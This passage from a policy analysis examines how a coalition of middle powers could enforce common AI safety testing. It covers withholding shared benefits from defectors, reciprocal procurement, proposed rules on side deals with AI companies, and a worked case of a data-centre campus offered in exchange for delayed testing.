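The coalition gave way before it had used the backstop on the profits American companies earn at home, which a transitional exemption had protected through 2025. Section 899 threatened investors across the members' economies, while each member stood to collect only a limited amount of extra tax. The other members might also have lost the whole agreement if they had kept resisting. They can still argue that American companies are subject to an American minimum tax, though it is looser.

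However, the members kept the domestic top-up tax. France can still tax an American company's French profits up to 15 per cent, but the settlement limits its ability to tax profits earned in Texas or Ireland. This suggests that a safety coalition could more easily defend a test for models used in members' hospitals than a rule on how American companies train models in the United States. The inference is tentative, because Washington also attacked Britain's digital tax and online safety rules, which apply only to business in Britain.

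### What an AI coalition could withhold

The things an AI coalition could share differ a great deal in how easily members can withhold them from a defector.

| Benefit | Can members withhold it from a defector? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared compute | Yes, if they control the machines | The chips need American export licences |
| Joint purchasing | Yes, when the next contract starts | A large member may get good terms alone |
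| Common test results | Only until someone publishes them | Hiding an urgent warning could hurt everyone |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Yes, by rejecting that member's certificates | The company can get its certificate elsewhere |
| Access to members' markets | Yes, for the defector's AI companies | No effect on a country that sells no AI |
| Fewer dangerous models in use | No | The defector is safer too |

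Shared compute is the easiest of these benefits to divide. If a member pays for a tenth of a cluster and receives a tenth of its computing time, the others can reassign that time when the member defects. But a defector that hosts the machines can cut off everyone else, so the members would do better to spread the machines over several countries.

The coalition could penalize a former member by withholding early drafts of test results, testing methods and the details of a model's weaknesses. It should still share urgent warnings, even though they are the most valuable information in an emergency, because withholding them could also harm the remaining members. If members knew that a model could help criminals attack power grids and didn't tell a former member, an attack there could spread to their own networks.

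Mutual recognition matches the penalty to the offence most closely. Suppose ten countries accept one another's tests, and a company has its model tested in Canada. If Canada relaxes its test to win a data centre, the other nine can stop accepting it. The company then needs a second test to sell in those countries, so a Canadian test is worth much less to it. The nine have to prove only that the Canadian test no longer meets the common standard, not why Canada relaxed it.

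The threat of losing market access puts more pressure on companies than on governments. Shutting a defector's AI firms out of coalition markets would worry South Korea or France, which have their own developers. It would hardly affect a country that only buys AI, so the coalition would need to threaten to withdraw that country's share of compute or its purchasing discount.

### Reciprocal procurement and its funding gap

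Brookings proposes reciprocal procurement, in which governments would commit a defined share of their spending in areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics for a set period. European suppliers could compete for Japanese and Korean contracts, and vice versa. Members would get access to shared computing and models in proportion to their contributions, and would lose it if they stopped contributing or closed their markets. A supermajority would decide on major allocations, so that no single government could block them.

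EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work, according to Brookings. One per cent of that would be €20 billion a year, twice the total public money on offer for the EU's AI gigafactories. Companies could borrow against firm orders of that size before they had a product to sell. Airbus had firm orders from its first customers and a single company responsible for delivering the aircraft. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had neither and never produced a competitor to the American providers.

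But most of the €2 trillion already pays for things that AI can't replace, and the orders would not cover the cost of building the industry. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could now provide tens of billions. Brookings acknowledges this gap and suggests a European bond to help close it, but the EU has not agreed on how to repay such borrowing, and its budget rules require unanimity.

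Timing is also a problem. Japan's Noetra project plans a general model for around the 2028 fiscal year and one for robots around 2030, and the first European gigafactories should open in about mid-2028. An American company can offer a government a working model now. Until the shared projects deliver something, a member would give up little by leaving them.

Binding purchases could also create a new reason to defect. If a hospital can buy an American system for €100 million and a comparable coalition product costs €130 million, the commitment costs the hospital €30 million. France, Germany, Japan and South Korea might accept that because their own companies would win many of the contracts, but Portugal or New Zealand might not. The coalition could follow the Montreal Protocol and compensate the countries that mostly buy, but this would add to the funding gap.

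Members also have legal obligations to outside suppliers. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which the United States has joined and China has not, limits discrimination against companies from other signatories. Brookings recommends using the agreement's security exceptions aggressively and basing the rules on performance and reciprocity as well as nationality. A safety test that every supplier had to pass would probably be easier to defend than a preference for European or Japanese firms.

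The proposal would not by itself protect safety commitments. Members could still make deals with American or Chinese companies, as long as they did not divert shared assets or accept terms that undermined the coalition's security. Brookings does not define "security". The rule would presumably forbid a deal that gave a foreign company control of shared data, but it might allow one that led a government to weaken a safety test. The coalition could fix this by making the common test a condition of every purchase under the scheme.

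### Market access in exchange for safety

Catalini and colleagues propose making safety a condition of entry to a much larger market. Democracies would form a coalition that admits AI services only if they meet verifiable standards, and would use "digital border measures" against uncertified ones. Companies could supply cryptographic receipts, which are very hard to forge and let a customer check which version of a model did the work. The proposal is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't specify who would issue certificates or block a service.

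Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and that countries without a certificate be unable to import advanced chips. This would be a strong penalty because chips are physical goods that come from a handful of suppliers. Belfield acknowledges that it would work less well if developers learned to train dangerous models with far less computing power.

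Both proposals would be much stronger with the United States as a member. Belfield's proposal builds on American export controls, and Catalini and colleagues' "world's largest markets" presumably include the American one. Middle powers could refuse to export Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips to countries without a certificate, but Brookings warns against using such goods as leverage because that would invite a confrontation with Washington, which might end as the one over the minimum tax did.

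Middle powers could still set conditions for their own markets, and the EU's market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. A company deciding whether to comply would consider both the cost of the test and the delay. Suppose it expects a new model to earn $2 billion a year in the coalition's countries. A $20 million test is a minor expense, but waiting three months for the result costs $500 million in sales. The company could reduce that loss by launching elsewhere first, which would leave the members' hospitals and businesses with older models. Members could reduce both problems by testing a model before its launch, as Britain's institute did with the safeguards on Fable 5, and by agreeing on a deadline for the result.

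## Side-deal rules for an AI coalition

A coalition that banned all side deals would probably have few members, because most middle powers need AI from abroad and must negotiate to get it. It would do better to let members sign deals but ban terms that harm other members.

### The case for import agreements

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that middle powers need frontier models but cannot build them. Without these models, firms would lose business to better-equipped rivals, and governments would face attackers with better tools than their own. Only the United States and China have enough capital, energy, chips and talent to build a frontier model. The most ambitious middle-power projects would only match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. Leicht thinks a half-funded national project could be worse than none, because ministers who have paid for it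 will keep waiting for results and may push companies to use inferior models. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, conclude that middle powers should compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues instead that these countries could build competitive models if they pooled their computing power. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but expects that keeping up with the frontier would take much more investment. After the June cut-off, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, put the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years and doubted that any group of governments would pay it. Even if they did, the project might need two years to produce a frontier model, and its members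 would have to import AI until then.

Leicht therefore wants governments to import AI on better terms. A supplier may raise its prices, reduce supply when computing power is short, or cut a country off. A country can protect itself against high prices by being able to switch models, and against shortages by buying from data centres in several places. Nothing protects it fully against a cut-off, but it can run its most sensitive services on secure computers at home and keep a weaker model from an ally as a fallback. Leicht prefers "compute for access" contracts, long-term agreements in which a country hosts data centres and the developer guarantees access for its ministries and companies. Leicht has also co-written a report on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies, and believes both sides would gain.

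Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives similar advice to countries that choose to align with one of the two AI powers. It says they should put the terms in writing, including guarantees of access and the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement. They should also keep enough experts to be able to evaluate foreign systems and to leave the arrangement if the terms get worse. The report recommends using assets such as energy and market access as leverage when they align, presumably because a country has less to bargain with once it depends on the supplier.

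A deal can also improve safety. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect countries that host the computing to have a substantial say over which safety evaluations a model must pass. A government can more easily inspect a company that has already spent billions on a site in the country. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo drawing on a June workshop, describes a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to frontier models and the importing country makes safety and security commitments. According to the memo, few countries currently trust American guarantees, and commitments about catastrophic risks have little appeal in much of the world.

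### When sensible deals still weaken the group

Suppose five members each sign an import deal worth 4 to them, and each deal contains an exemption from common testing that leaves every other member 1.5 worse off. Each member gains 4 from its own deal and loses 6 from the other four, so all five end up 2 worse off than if nobody had signed. If each deal were still worth 3 without the exemption, all five members could gain 3 by dropping it together. But a member that was the only one to drop it would give up 1 and still lose 6 from the other deals.

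One clause causes the damage in this example, and the deal would keep most of its value without it. A deal that brings in foreign models under the common rules may do the group no harm. Side deals are most dangerous when members rely on one another's tests, compete for the same data centre and cannot see what the others have promised.

It grows when a deal is hard to leave. Leicht's essay on the companies' strategy, *The Future of AI Export Deals*, explains that a developer can make leaving expensive by exporting infrastructure along with its models. The contract may allow only that developer's models, or the chips may run them much better than other developers' models.

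Outsiders may also want to divide the members. According to Stanford FSI, the US government could see an independent group of middle powers as a security challenge, which would give it a reason to offer individual members deals that weaken the group. Leicht imagines the United States offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse.

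All of this is compatible with the case for importing, since Leicht also urges middle powers to negotiate jointly. A developer with too few staff to court every government may welcome a group of buyers that knows what it wants.

### Seven possible rules

The rules below are an original construction for illustration. No government has proposed them, and the numbers are only starting points.

| Rule | What a member would have to do | Nearest precedent |
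|---|---|---|
| Notification | Report a planned deal above a set size | Article 32.10 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement |
| Short review | Wait up to eight weeks before signing | EU energy review |
| Safety floor | Include minimum safety terms | EU principles on agreements about the International Criminal Court |
| Publication | Publish every clause about regulation | None close; Article 32.10 shows the text only to the other governments |
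| No promises not to regulate | Refuse terms that delay or weaken a safety rule | Caribbean guidelines on investment treaties |
| Best terms for all | Ask the supplier to offer every member the same access to models | PAHO's vaccine fund |
| Graduated penalties | Lose shared benefits in steps after a breach | Paris Club; World Trade Organization |

A member would report any planned deal involving at least 100 MW of computing or €100 million of public money. It would also report any text, whatever the size or title, that mentions the member's AI regulation or its membership of other groups. Related contracts would count as one deal, so that a ministry could not avoid reporting a large purchase by splitting it into small ones. Deals with foreign governments and deals by state-owned companies would count too. A private lease would count only if the state gave something for it, such as land,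 a grid connection or a change in the law.

The other members would have four weeks to raise doubts and four more to give an opinion. If they raised no doubts, the member could sign. The EU allows more time for energy agreements, but AI companies care a great deal about speed. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life. That suggests about $100 million a week for a 1 GW campus, so an eight-week standstill could cost nearly $800 million. But they also estimate that an average American project takes two years from approval to first operation. If the review ran alongside the permits, it might not delay the campus.

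The safety floor would contain four terms:

- the host may test the supplier's models before release and publish the results;
- the supplier reports serious incidents to the host, which may share the reports with other members;
- the host may suspend the service for safety reasons without paying a penalty;
- the supplier helps to move data and services elsewhere if the agreement ends.

The last two terms follow Chatham House's advice on suspension and exit. A right to test is more useful than a general promise of safety because it lets the host check whether the supplier is keeping that promise.

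Prices could stay confidential, but voters and other members could read any promise a government made about regulation. The ban on promises not to regulate would cover temporary delays as well as permanent exemptions. Some likely members have already signed texts such as the "pro-growth" statement of June 2026. They could publicly declare that nothing in the statement limits the common test. If the US government objected, that would show how it interprets the statement.

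The rule on best terms would apply only to model access, including prices, release dates and access for testers, because a company can sell the same model to every member but can't build the same campus in all of them. Suppliers would probably resist or evade the rule, as with the vaccine fund's lowest-price clause.

A member would have 60 days to correct a breach. If it did not, it would lose first its access to confidential test results, then the other members' recognition of its test certificates, and finally its share of joint computing. Each penalty would take effect unless all the other members voted to stop it, so a company could not rescue a defector by winning over one government. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes trade law's move to a similar rule. Either party to a dispute could once block a ruling, but under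 the World Trade Organization the ruling and the right to retaliate stand unless every member agrees to reject them.

### An invented case: a 1 GW campus

Suppose eight countries, A to H, have agreed to start mandatory testing of frontier models in January 2028. A company offers A a 1 GW campus if A delays testing by two years. At Leicht's estimate of $275–300 billion for 5–6 GW, the campus would cost about $50 billion. Most of that would go to imported chips, so assume A expects only $3 billion in taxes, wages and other benefits.

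A notifies the other members before signing, because the campus is far above the size threshold and the offer mentions regulation. Within four weeks the reviewers approve the campus but reject the delay. Their decision applies to all eight members, so the company can't take the same clause to B. This removes the kind of competition that led developing countries to sign investment treaties, although the company could still go to a country outside the coalition.

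The members then prepare a joint counter-offer, so they need to know how much the delay would cost the company. Suppose a new model earns $200 million a month across the coalition, or $25 million in each of the eight countries, and the test would delay its launch by three months. If the company launches four models in the two years, avoiding the test in A saves it $300 million. If the other seven members copied A, the company would save $2.4 billion in total, so it may care more about the precedent than about the savings in A.

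The coalition can reduce that figure by promising to finish each test within a month. Avoiding the delay would then be worth only $800 million to the company, even if everyone copied A. A can also offer to connect the campus to the grid three months sooner. If a year's delay costs a 1 GW campus about $5 billion, connecting three months sooner is worth about $1.25 billion. That is more than the company would gain from the weaker test, and the faster connection does not harm the other members. This only works if A can build the connection faster.

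If the company accepts, A gets the campus with the safety floor in the contract, and testing starts on time. If it refuses, A must decide whether the clause is worth the penalties. Assume the penalties would take away benefits worth $1 billion to A. The value of accepting the clause is the increase in A's chance of getting the campus, multiplied by $3 billion. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the company would build anyway, the clause adds at most 30 percentage points, worth $900 million, and A should refuse it. If that chance is only 50 per cent, the clause is worth up to $1.5 billion, and A should accept it despite the penalties. A good counter-offer therefore makes the penalties more effective, because it raises the chance that A gets the campus without the clause.

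If A signs, it breaks the ban at once, and the other seven stop sending it confidential results after 60 days. From January 2028 they also reject certificates from A, whose test is not in force. If A still has not complied after a further six months, its share of the joint computers goes to the others.

Each step could fail in several ways.

| Step | Secrecy | Urgency | US pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
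| Notice | The company states its condition only in conversation | A signs first and reports later | Washington asks A to classify the deal as a security matter |
| Review | A withholds a side letter | The company sets a ten-day deadline | Officials lobby the reviewing governments one by one |
| Counter-offer | Members don't know what rival sites have offered | Eight treasuries can't agree in time on who pays | Washington links chip licences to the delay |
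| A's decision | A calls the delay a technical adjustment | Ministers want the jobs before an election | A tariff threat makes refusal cost more than the campus is worth |
| Penalty | A disputes that it made any promise | The others need A's help in a crisis | Washington threatens the members that carry out the penalty |

Members could make secrecy harder by requiring a second disclosure. Any government that delayed or weakened a safety rule would have to list its talks with AI companies over the previous year. Officials could still lie, but they would have to hide talks they were required to list, rather than just stay silent. A government could also lose recognition without proof that it had made a secret promise.

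An artificial deadline is easier to resist than it looks, because a company that needs two years to build can usually wait four weeks, and A could let preparatory work start during the review. The danger is greater when the deadline is real, for instance because another country has a site with a grid connection ready.

US pressure is the most serious threat. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said Washington might retaliate against a middle-power project to build frontier AI by imposing tariffs on unrelated goods, reducing intelligence cooperation or restricting chips. The coalition's rules would provoke the United States less than such a project, but coalition members would be open to the same threats. If Washington withheld chip licences until A delayed the test, faster testing and a better grid connection would not bring the campus back.

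The members could threaten to withhold something in return. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers pool assets such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips and Norwegian energy to bargain for access to frontier models. The essay acknowledges that the Dutch machines have given the Netherlands almost no leverage so far, because the United States can retaliate through security, finance and trade. A joint threat might work better than a Dutch threat alone, but Stanford FSI cautions that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers look for other suppliers.

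### What the rules would miss

The rules would catch existing agreements between governments more reliably than existing deals with companies. The US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal mentions AI policy, so Britain would have had to notify it. A member that accepted a duty to consult Washington, as Malaysia did, would have had to report and publish that clause. Chile's memorandum with OpenAI would probably have escaped the rules, although later contracts could bring it over the spending threshold.

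Stargate UK would also have escaped review. Leicht's estimate of 5–6 GW for 3 million chips works out at just under 2 kilowatts per chip, so even the full 31,000 chips would have needed only about 57 MW. A threshold of 50 MW would have covered the full project but not the 8,000 chips planned for the first stage. No threshold would have helped when OpenAI paused the project and blamed regulation, because a public complaint is not an agreement that anyone could submit for review.

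The duty to notify depends on a deal's contents, so governments would gain little by renaming it. Vague wording is a greater problem. A promise to "support innovation" might mean a research grant or a weaker test, and reviewers would have to ask the government to state in writing which it meant. Reviewers could also receive too many harmless texts, because almost every AI agreement mentions innovation. Deals below the size threshold could therefore go through automatically if the government declared that they did not affect the common rules.

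Governments can use open-weight models without a deal, so the rules would not cover these models, and the coalition would have to regulate their use separately. Catalini and colleagues argue that these models have already spread much of the potential for harm, and that controls on physical inputs such as chips will weaken as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Still, the models could make it easier for a government to refuse a bad clause, because Chatham House suggests that a government that can run several of them depends less on any single supplier.

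### A small strict group or a large loose one

Strict rules could keep governments out of the coalition. Some scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign, much as a school orchestra that rehearses less can avoid mistakes by playing easier music. A high rate of compliance may only show that the treaties require little.

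A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In one worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even permanent retaliation sustains a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen. In an AI coalition, as with the tariffs in a climate club, weak penalties would sustain only light duties, such as reporting deals.

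Downs and colleagues suggest that a group can cooperate more deeply by admitting only states that will rarely need to defect. They say they do not know whether states must choose between deep cooperation and wide membership.

Later research gives some reason for optimism. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, separate depth into several treaty features and find that specific obligations reduce participation, but monitoring and enforcement do not. Assistance for members raises participation substantially, and dispute settlement procedures also tend to raise it. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* adds that the few studies comparing agreements offer little support for a simple trade-off.

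These findings suggest that the coalition could keep its penalties and attract members by helping them, for example with lawyers who negotiate for small countries. But the orchestra problem may affect this research too, because governments may accept enforcement clauses mainly in treaties they expect to find easy to keep. The rules on side deals would also have to be fairly specific to work, and specific obligations do seem to keep countries out.

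Whether a small or a large group is better depends on how many members would actually refuse an untested model. Suppose four strict members buy $1 billion of AI services a year from a company, and all four would refuse. The company then risks $1 billion in annual sales by skipping the test. A looser group of 15 buys $3 billion a year, but if the members who would refuse make only a fifth of those purchases, the company risks just $600 million. The larger group puts more pressure on the company only if the members who would refuse make more than a third of the group's purchases.

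A small group might also lack the members it needs most. Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely core of a project to build frontier AI, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Those three countries might find a testing agreement easier to accept, since it would challenge the United States less. But if Britain stayed out, the group would lack its AI Security Institute.

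*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* makes a stricter proposal, in which a coalition would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members to push others into a verification scheme. That might create enough pressure to make joining worthwhile, but would also invite retaliation before the coalition was large enough to withstand it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) keeps decisions in a small executive council, led by the United States and China, so that the agreement can respond quickly. A middle-power coalition without those two leaders could similarly have a wide membership and a small panel that reviews deals.

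Members could also accept different levels of obligation. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* cites the political scientist Michael Gilligan's argument that the conflict between depth and membership disappears when countries may set their policies at different levels. Gilligan (2004) gives the example of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, which began with 23 members. It invited states widely and did not exclude those that others considered too protectionist. Different levels work less well for a common test, because companies can launch their models in the country with the weakest test. They suit notification and publication better, because each additional member reveals more deals whatever the others do.

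A coalition could therefore ask all its members to report their deals and publish the regulatory clauses, but apply the common test, the full safety floor and the penalties only to an inner group. The inner group would recognise only its own members' certificates.

The inner group would also need rules that it can easily check. Downs and colleagues describe how governments tried for more than two decades, with little success, to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea. In 1978 they began to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port. Detention cost a ship's operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. An AI coalition could require hospitals, ministries and cloud companies to check for a test certificate before they use a model, which they could do without knowing what a minister had promised a company.

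Notification could start before members agree on penalties, since it places little burden on them and does not require them to give up a deal. It would also help them choose the inner group, because a government that refuses to show its partners a clause about regulation is unlikely to keep to a common test when that could mean losing a data centre.
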